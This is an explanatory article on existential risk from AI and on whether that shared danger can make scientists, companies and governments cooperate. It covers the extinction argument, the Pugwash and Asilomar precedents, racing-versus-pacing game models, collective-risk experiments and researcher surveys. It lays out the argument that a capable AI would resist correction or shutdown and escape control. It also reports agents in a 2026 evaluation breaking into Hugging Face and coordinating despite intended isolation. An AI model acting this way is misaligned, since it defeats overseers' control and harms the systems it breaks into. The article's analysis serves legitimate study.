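# Existential risk from AI as a reason for broad coalitions among scientists, institutions and governments

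## The risk in question and the first efforts to organise around it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Since the mid-2010s, researchers who take this possibility seriously have tried to unite fellow scientists, company staff, churches, unions and competing governments in acting on it. They believe these groups have a reason to cooperate because the danger threatens everyone.

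People who sign the same warning about AI often have different dangers in mind. Catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. It covers any risk of very large harm, including harm that humanity would survive, such as a cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a month. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It need not be catastrophic, since a system could escape its operators' control for an afternoon and hurt nobody.

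### The core argument

The argument that AI could end in extinction does not depend on malice or consciousness in a machine. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that plan, persuade, write software and do research better than people can, and give those systems the means to act in the world.
2. The systems end up pursuing goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
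3. People fail to correct the difference, because they notice it too late or because the systems prevent them.
4. From then on the systems' goals settle what happens, and human survival has no protected place among them.

The oldest dispute is over whether anyone will build such systems. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to develop the argument, thought it likely but did not call it certain. Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini point out in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that Bostrom's position depends on technological progress continuing and superintelligence being feasible, and that he granted nobody could guarantee either.

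A modern system's goals can differ from the intended ones because developers train the system instead of programming its goals directly. They adjust billions of numerical settings until its behaviour scores well on the examples they have. Many different goals could produce the same good scores, so developers cannot tell from the scores alone which one the system has. Bostrom added that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, including goals that people would find worthless.

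The argument depends mostly on whether people could correct a faulty system. A system is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it has more money and computing power. So a capable enough system would have reason to resist correction even if no engineer gave it a wish to survive. One objection is that engineers find and repair faults in weak systems before they build strong ones, as aircraft makers do. Defenders of the argument answer that a test on a system people can outwit is poor evidence about one they cannot, and that the failure might leave nobody to learn from it. Competition makes repair harder still, because developers in a race have little time for it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first, since they had so much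 to gain.

None of this gives a probability. One can accept that every step is possible and still think the whole sequence is remote. If people interrupted the sequence halfway, the result might be a catastrophe but not an existential one. Fisher and Severini argue that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreeing about things outside their technical competence, such as whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Knowing how today's systems work doesn't settle much about hypothetical ones. This is awkward for a movement that relies on scientific authority, because officials have no better source of advice.

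### Expert networks and two precedents

The political scientist Peter Haas called the groups that officials turn to in such a position "epistemic communities". *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on expert influence, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

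Experts gain influence when officials don't understand a problem. Haas thought that states often don't know their own interests on technical problems, although international relations scholars had tended to assume that they do. A minister who does not know how industrial chemicals affect the ozone layer cannot work out whether the country should want a treaty. Experts explain the causes and effects, and either the minister or the experts themselves then work out the national interest. If one network advises several governments, those governments' aims may converge. The experts' influence can last if they win posts in ministries and international secretariats, and governments sometimes create a permanent body for expert advice, as they did with the climate panel IPCC. Officials rarely seek such advice unprompted. In Haas's account, it often takes a crisis to make them break from habit, though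 an alarming scientific report can have the same effect.

Haas acknowledged that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue. Earlier studies of American science policy had found scientists' influence slight and short-lived. Haas also left open whether leaders who defer to experts do so because they find the advice credible or only because they want help with goals they already had. Researchers worried about AI fit the definition imperfectly because other experts dispute their causal beliefs, though almost no one disputes the value they place on avoiding extinction.

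Scientists had tried to organise around a threat to the species before. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk about nuclear war called "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought a modest first step would be an authoritative statement of scientific opinion. The result was *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which had eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein. They wrote as "members of the species Man" and promised to say nothing that would appeal to one side of the Cold War over the other. They reported that the best-informed people thought the end of the human race was possible, though not certain, and that nobody could rule it out. Most AI warnings take the same form. Signatories who disagreed on details kept the common text and put their reservations in notes. The physicist Frédéric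 Joliot-Curie wanted any limits on national sovereignty to be agreed by all, and the geneticist Hermann Muller wanted disarmament to be balanced. The manifesto asked scientists to meet in conference, and asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully. Governments did not renounce war, but the conference met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, led to the Pugwash Conferences, a lasting forum for scientists from rival states.

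Twenty years later molecular biologists asked for something much smaller. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium or virus might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group under Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to postpone the most dangerous experiments until a conference could assess them. The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 153 participants, 133 of them molecular biologists, and describes a debate that made no progress while the choice seemed to be between a ban and no ban. Berg recalled that a proposal to grade experiments by risk and match the precautions to the grade ended the deadlock. Sydney Brenner added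 the idea of engineering bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, accordingly recommended that most work resume under four levels of containment. They asked scientists to defer a short list of experiments, among them cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of anything able to make a harmful product. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces how the US National Institutes of Health then held a hearing, heard objections, and in July 1976 published binding conditions for the research it funded.

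The biologists got more than Russell's group because they asked for less and ran the risky experiments themselves, so an agreement among them could stop the work. Many also depended on public funders who could write the agreed limits into grants. Restraint was compatible with profit too. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that the local rules that grew out of the controversy around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry instead of hindering it. But the organisers secured agreement partly by narrowing the agenda and the guest list. They discussed how to do the research but not whether to do it, and they excluded biological warfare. According to Peterson, they declined to invite a young researcher from the radical group Science for the People, whom an invited member had suggested as a replacement. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time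 and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, is one reason to doubt how representative the meeting was.

### From Cambridge to Puerto Rico

The effort on AI began with small institutions. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge to study technologies that might threaten human extinction. In March 2014 Tallinn and four others, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared the same year, and Fisher and Severini credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion about the risk. By then Stephen Hawking and Elon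 Musk had publicly warned that superhuman AI might end the human race. None of these people spoke for AI researchers as a profession, and many in the field heard the warnings as an attack on their work.

The Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers to a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, and its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The organising committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Norvig's co-author on the standard AI textbook. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. Long afternoon breaks left time for conversation by the sea. Some sessions covered jobs, law and the timing of human-level AI. One called "Intelligence explosion: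 science or fiction?" was about the idea that AI systems might improve themselves faster and faster. Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, spoke at that session.

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute circulated at the meeting, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild and does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". Its signers observed that AI was progressing steadily, that it might help eradicate disease and poverty, and that it had "pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant systems that do what people want. The attached list of research questions did cover the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems, but only after self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and the labour market. Tegmark wanted wording acceptable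 both to people who feared superintelligence and to those, such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning the field.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter. When the field's main American society reprinted it in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000 signers, and the total later passed 11,000. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of the neural-network methods behind today's AI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signers agreed that safety research was important and timely, a position LeCun did not contradict when he later became one of the best-known critics of the extinction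 argument. The letter is good evidence that by 2015 leading researchers were willing to publicly support work on AI safety, but almost no evidence of how many of them expected a catastrophe.

The letter helped to bring in money. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* reported a $10 million gift from Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, credits the letter and quotes Musk: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk was already sympathetic, since he advised both institutes and had just spoken at the conference. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, worth about $7 million in all. Their projects included teaching AI systems what people prefer by observing them, getting systems to explain their decisions, keeping weapons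 under human control, and an Oxford–Cambridge centre for AI policy. Among the winners were Tom Dietterich, then president of the field's main society, and Manuela Veloso, a past president.

The rest of that $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added $1,186,000 once it saw more good proposals than Musk's share could cover. As Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains, its staff saw the programme as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and they cared as much about drawing academics in as about any single result. They also worried that the research might prove useless and that small budgets might have put off strong applicants. This perhaps explained why deep learning, the technique behind nearly all later frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time), was somewhat under-represented among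 the winners. They thought attention to the subject might bring on "counterproductive regulation", though on balance they expected their grant to lower that risk. Their successors in funding AI safety research would spend much of the next decade asking for laws.

In January 2017 FLI held a second, larger meeting, this time at Asilomar itself. Participants debated a long list of draft principles, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Several of these Asilomar AI Principles went well beyond the 2015 letter, calling for developers to cooperate so that no one cuts corners on safety, for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for superintelligence to serve all of humanity. Bengio and LeCun were again among the signers. The principles may have influenced the guidelines on AI that the OECD, a club of mostly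 rich countries, adopted in 2019. The meeting only partly followed the 1975 precedent, because the AI researchers deferred no work and no funder backed their principles. The biologists had come to Asilomar with a pause already in force and left with a list of experiments to defer, which a funder then turned into rules.

Discussion of the risk spread beyond conferences after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 FLI called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited AI scientists' warnings, less than two weeks after many of them had signed a one-sentence statement on extinction. The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety that November. In October 2025 FLI published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that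 it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026, with backers from the American left and right, and had more than a million signatures by September. In July 2026 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that large numbers of agents had coordinated although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company over it in November.

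## Why a shared danger can make cooperation rational, and when it does not

The argument that competing AI developers have a common interest starts from the fact that extinction would kill the winner of a race as well as the losers. Somebody gains when one company takes another's market, but an AI system that escaped human control would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) adds that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers as well as the risk of losing control, and states that put survival first should want to avoid both.

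A common interest does not guarantee cooperation. Fishing fleets all benefit from leaving enough fish to breed, yet they often overfish. In July 2026, while employees of the leading companies were signing the statement Pacing the Frontier, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies as facing the same problem, because any lab or country that slowed alone risked defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back than if both defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find the same assumption at the centre of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most thinking work. They reject it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

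The fear of being the only one to slow down exists in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so it does not by itself distinguish the two. In an assurance game (which some researchers call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game), each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and defection if it does not. A developer that was certain its rivals would slow down would therefore slow down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would use the chance to get ahead.

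### A game of pacing and racing

Suppose two developers must each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace or to race. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. If both pace, each developer's payoff is set to 0 as a baseline, though pacing may still have drawbacks and risks. A developer that races alone gains *g* in money and power, and the one that lags behind loses *d*. If both race, neither gets ahead and these gains and losses cancel. Racing also creates a chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses *L*, with probability *q1* if one races and *q2* if both do.

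If its rival paces, a developer gets 0 by pacing and *g* − *q1·L* by racing. So mutual pacing is stable when *q1·L* is greater than *g*, because neither side gains by racing alone.

If the rival races, a developer gets −*d* − *q1·L* by pacing and −*q2·L* by racing. Mutual racing is therefore stable when (*q2* − *q1*)·*L* is less than *d*. The developer already faces the danger its rival creates, so it weighs only the extra danger it would add by racing too.

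The table works this out for *g* = *d* = 10 and *L* = 200.

| What happens | Payoff to the developer | *q1* = 0.10, *q2* = 0.12 | *q1* = 0.03, *q2* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival paces | *g* − *q1·L* | −10 | +4 |
| It paces, the rival races | −*d* − *q1·L* | −30 | −16 |
| Both race | −*q2·L* | −24 | −10 |

With the lower probabilities, a developer does better by racing whether its rival paces (4 rather than 0) or races (−10 rather than −16). Both therefore race and get −10 when they could have had 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With the higher probabilities, a developer will pace if it expects its rival to pace and race if it expects its rival to race, which is an assurance game. The greater danger has made mutual pacing possible, but mutual racing is just as stable.

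Each developer's best choice changes with the values of *q1* and *q2*. If a second racer adds much more danger, say *q1* = 0.10 and *q2* = 0.20, each developer should pace even if its rival races. If *q1* = 0.03 and *q2* = 0.10, each wants to race only if the other doesn't.

Only the probabilities differ between the two columns of the table; the prizes and the size of the catastrophe are the same. Nobody can measure those probabilities, so which game the developers are playing depends on what they believe about the risk. With these payoffs, mutual pacing becomes stable once *q1* passes 5 per cent, and a worse catastrophe lowers that threshold. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, describes a similar game in which the winner collects the prize only if the AI turns out to be safe. In that game, an agreement is feasible at a 10 per cent risk of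 doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 per cent risk if it is 99 times as bad. In surveys, many AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. One reader replied that the essay might understate how much leaders value winning, since fast progress could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

The published models mostly agree on this structure. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. If a normal programme beats an accelerated one 30 per cent of the time, and coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, a gain worth 20. If the countries count the added danger as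 a loss of less than 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If they count it as more than 20, it is a coordination game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that both countries see it alike. In a later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

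A shared danger can make cooperation rational even for companies that care only about their own profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, which can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can go, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but both firms keeping pace with safety research indefinitely is not. In a middle range, either can be an equilibrium, and when the risk is high, the firms no longer sustain an all-out race. Faster progress in safety research favours keeping pace with it, because the firms give up less growth by doing so.

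*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a worse catastrophe deters no one and even widens the conditions under which rational players deploy an AI system despite expecting to lose by it. The results differ mostly because the winner in this model takes nearly everything, so a player that waits gives up almost all it could have had and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. In the simple game, this is like making *g* and *d* enormous. Whether coming second in AI would be close to worthless is an open question, and people who favour racing tend to answer it differently from those who favour pacing.

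### When the two sides believe different things

Suppose one developer believes the higher probabilities in the table and the other believes the lower ones. The less worried developer races whatever its rival does. The more worried one expects this and races too, because it estimates a loss of 30 from lagging and 24 from racing. It does so even though it thinks the race has a 12 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and it would have paced if its rival had. Persuading only one side of the danger may therefore not change what either side does.

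Two worried developers can also fail to cooperate if each suspects the other of being a doubter. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will pace. The expected value of pacing is then −30(1 − *p*), and that of racing is −10*p* − 24(1 − *p*), so pacing is better only when *p* is above 0.375. A developer that thinks there is a two-in-three chance of facing a doubter will race, and so will a rival that reasons the same way, although both would have paced if each had known the other was worried.

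That is why Abraham and colleagues want coordination to rest on common knowledge of the risks, which means that everyone knows of them, knows that others know, and so on. Two governments that had each secretly reached the same alarming conclusion would not have common knowledge. Signing a joint public statement would bring them closer to it but would not fully establish it. Even a developer that intends to race is better off if its rival paces (−10 against −24), so it has reason to sign whatever it believes.

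Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that governments are moving towards the point where a moratorium on superintelligence would serve their own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. At about 8.9 times, each state would do best to pause whatever the other did. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to win.

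The model is useful, but the evidence that governments are approaching the threshold is weak. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the British summit of 2023 as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, but a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still care more about winning. Roussel and colleagues also treat the cost as objective and the same for both sides, and leave differing beliefs to later work. Two members of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

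### How competition erodes precautions

Besides pacing or racing, a developer can keep building but spend less on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this option well before the present competition began.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is no better than a disaster.

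When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level *s* slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s·e*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e·n*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety, because each is less likely to have won anyway and so has less to lose by lowering its safety level.

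For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Only its own | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and mergers because, in their model, halving the enmity between two teams that know everything about each other cuts the risk of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent. They were more surprised to find that information can increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. However, if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because the winner is less likely to be weak and desperate.

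The teams in this model choose their precautions once, and they cannot make a deal or react when someone breaks it, so the result is not a general argument for secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and secrecy is harmful. If pacing means going at half speed, a firm that cheats for six months before anyone notices gains three months' worth of full-speed progress. In the middle range of risk, if the hazard never rises too far, firms keep pacing only if cheating is discovered soon enough. The two results are compatible because they concern different information. A developer that knows a rival is close may be tempted to cut corners, but evidence that the rival has kept its promise may persuade it not to. Unfortunately, a capability test of a company's newest AI model would reveal both how close the company is and whether it has kept its promise.

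Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team never considers a disaster worse than victory by a rival it bitterly hates. A team that thought extinction far worse than losing would take more care than the teams in their model.

### Catastrophes in the laboratory

Economists and biologists have used games with small sums of money to test whether a shared threat produces cooperation. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot, without talking to the others. If the pot reached €120, they all kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each faced a 90 per cent chance of losing it. If every student gave €2 a round, each would keep €20 for certain, whereas if nobody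 gave anything, each would keep €4 on average. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

The size of the risk matters here, as it does in the pace-or-race game. At a 10 per cent chance of loss, each student would have kept €36 on average by giving nothing, so the group would have had no reason to protect the pot.

The Columbia economist Scott Barrett thought the failures were weak evidence about treaties. He attributes them mainly to the ban on talking, which treaty negotiators do not face (Barrett 2013, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*). He and Astrid Dannenberg ran an experiment in which players could talk (Barrett and Dannenberg 2012, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*). They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each,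 and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, a group that bought fewer than 150 chips triggered a catastrophe that cost each member €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played with these figures. Another ten faced a random loss between €10 and €20, another ten a random threshold between 100 and 200 chips, and the last ten both. The researchers drew the random values by spinning a computerised wheel, only after everyone had bought their chips.

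When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, no group avoided catastrophe. Sixteen of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four left themselves a risk of at least 80 per cent and lost when the wheel was spun. Students facing an uncertain threshold had pledged slightly more on average than those who knew the threshold, about 16 chips each against about 15, but they bought only about half as many as they pledged.

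Their incentives explain most of this, because uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the other nine have bought 135 chips and the threshold is 150, the last student can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Including the small payment for each chip, it is worth about €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the student who bought it.

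AI looks more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a sharp threshold. If the experiment is any guide, agreeing on how terrible extinction would be will do less for cooperation than agreeing on where the danger begins. That agreement would not have to be exact. A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that groups cope with a little uncertainty about the threshold but fail when there is a lot. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the later experiments and reports that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

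Barrett and Dannenberg recruited all their players from one university and let them all communicate, so the large gap between their groups probably came from the rules of the game rather than the players' characters. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how likely a real agreement is. The students had equal means, and they all believed the experimenters' account of the odds. They were paying for protection rather than racing for a prize. None of them was in the position of a state that doubts the risk, because even those who faced an uncertain loss knew it would be at least €10. Ministers and chief executives also act on behalf of other people, who can dismiss them. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, added that feature by letting groups elect players to decide for them, and found that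 voters preferred representatives who extorted cooperation from others.

### Inspection, free riding and the size of a treaty

A promise to develop AI carefully does little if nobody can check it. Abraham and colleagues show how a threat might make two countries keep such a promise over many rounds: both go carefully until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating. For companies, Fudenberg and Koh suggest bringing in outside evaluators such as METR, so that rivals learn about new models before their release. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that expects the next round to be the last has little to fear from later punishment. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, inspection slows the race during development but causes instability near the end, when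 one player may be about to break out. Inspection therefore looks most useful early on, while there is still time to respond to what inspectors find.

Free riding is a separate problem, and it grows with the number of parties. When there are only two, each side's restraint clearly matters, but a minor developer among fifty can reason that its own racing adds almost no danger, and still benefit from the others' restraint. No world government can force it to join a treaty, so economists ask whether the treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that, given its terms, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

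Barrett shows how such a treaty could have rescued the students who had to fill a €120 pot. Suppose all six sign up to pay €20 each. If one leaves, the other five do best to pay only €84 between them, because they know that the one who left will then find it worth paying the missing €36. That player ends up with €4 instead of the €20 they would have had by staying, so nobody leaves. In Barrett's phrase, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". But this depends on a known threshold and a very large net benefit from staying short of it. Without these conditions, Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though "small"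 can mean fewer than three countries or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

Broad membership can also weaken a treaty's requirements. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to attract countries, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once, and that achieving only one or two of these is easy. The UN's climate convention had nearly every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some cuts. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but in 2005 was emitting about 30 per cent more than its target allowed. After the American refusal, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests and other carbon sinks as a condition of ratifying, so the treaty kept them as members by requiring smaller cuts.

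The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter fits this pattern, since thousands of people signed it and signing committed them to little. A warning signed by many kinds of people still has some value, because it is harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion and everyone can see that everyone else has seen it. But it does not stop a developer that prefers to race.

An agreement to pace AI development might not need many members at first. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model by noting that computing power and talent are extremely concentrated. A small group could agree on real limits and then invite others, much as some countries have used bilateral climate deals to prompt action in the global talks. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, cite the joint announcement by the United States and China as an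 example, and note that most experts think small deals and universal talks can work together. But outsiders may catch up while the group's members hold back. Axios reported in July 2026 that models whose weights anyone can download were closing the gap with the leaders.

Members can penalize those who stay out. In the lower-risk version of the pace-or-race game, a developer gains 4 by racing alone. A penalty of more than 4 would remove the temptation and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Someone who thought the risk was zero would need a penalty of more than 10, but would not have to be persuaded that extinction was possible. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members for its success in protecting the ozone layer. Barrett also describes how the threat of retaliation led President George W. Bush to lift American steel tariffs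 in 2003, shortly before the European Union was due to impose tariffs of its own on goods that included Florida citrus fruit.

Members can also reduce the loss from falling behind, for example by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI. In the higher-risk version, reducing the laggard's loss from 10 to below 4 would make pacing the better choice even against a rival that races. This helps only with a developer that already takes the danger seriously. Members could still use the penalty on other developers, but Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

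## What AI researchers say about the risk

Whether AI developers could agree to slow down depends partly on what they believe about the danger, so it matters what the people who know the technology best believe. When António Guterres cited AI scientists' warnings in June 2023, he spoke as if they had a single view, and Fisher and Severini object that he passed over deep divisions. A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated proposition. Experts might agree on at least four propositions about human extinction from AI:

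1. It is possible.
2. It is likely.
3. Preventing it deserves priority.
4. A given policy, such as a pause, is the right way to prevent it.

Someone can think an AI catastrophe is unlikely and still think preventing it is urgent, and people who agree on the probability can disagree about policy. A passenger told that a plane has a 5 per cent chance of crashing expects it to land safely, but still wants the engineers to make fixing it their top priority. Two passengers who agree on the 5 per cent may disagree about whether to ground the whole fleet.

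### What conference authors estimated

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which in 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 people, 15 per cent of those contacted, took part in October 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, a response rate of 17 per cent.

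Grace and colleagues asked participants to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 per cent in all three surveys. The share of participants who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, even though ChatGPT came out and prominent scientists began to warn of extinction between those two surveys.

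In 2023 the team also asked each participant one of three more direct questions. The first asked for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe. The median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. The second limited the question to the next hundred years and also had a median of 5 per cent. The third asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and its median was 10 per cent.

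These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Fifty-eight per cent of participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, so most evidently thought extinction was possible. But most did not think it was likely, and 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Many gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

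The figures are too high if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and saying little about the subject in the invitation, and they found no sign of a bias large enough to matter. Only about 10 per cent of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners probably did not dominate the sample, but most participants were estimating a risk they had not thought about much.

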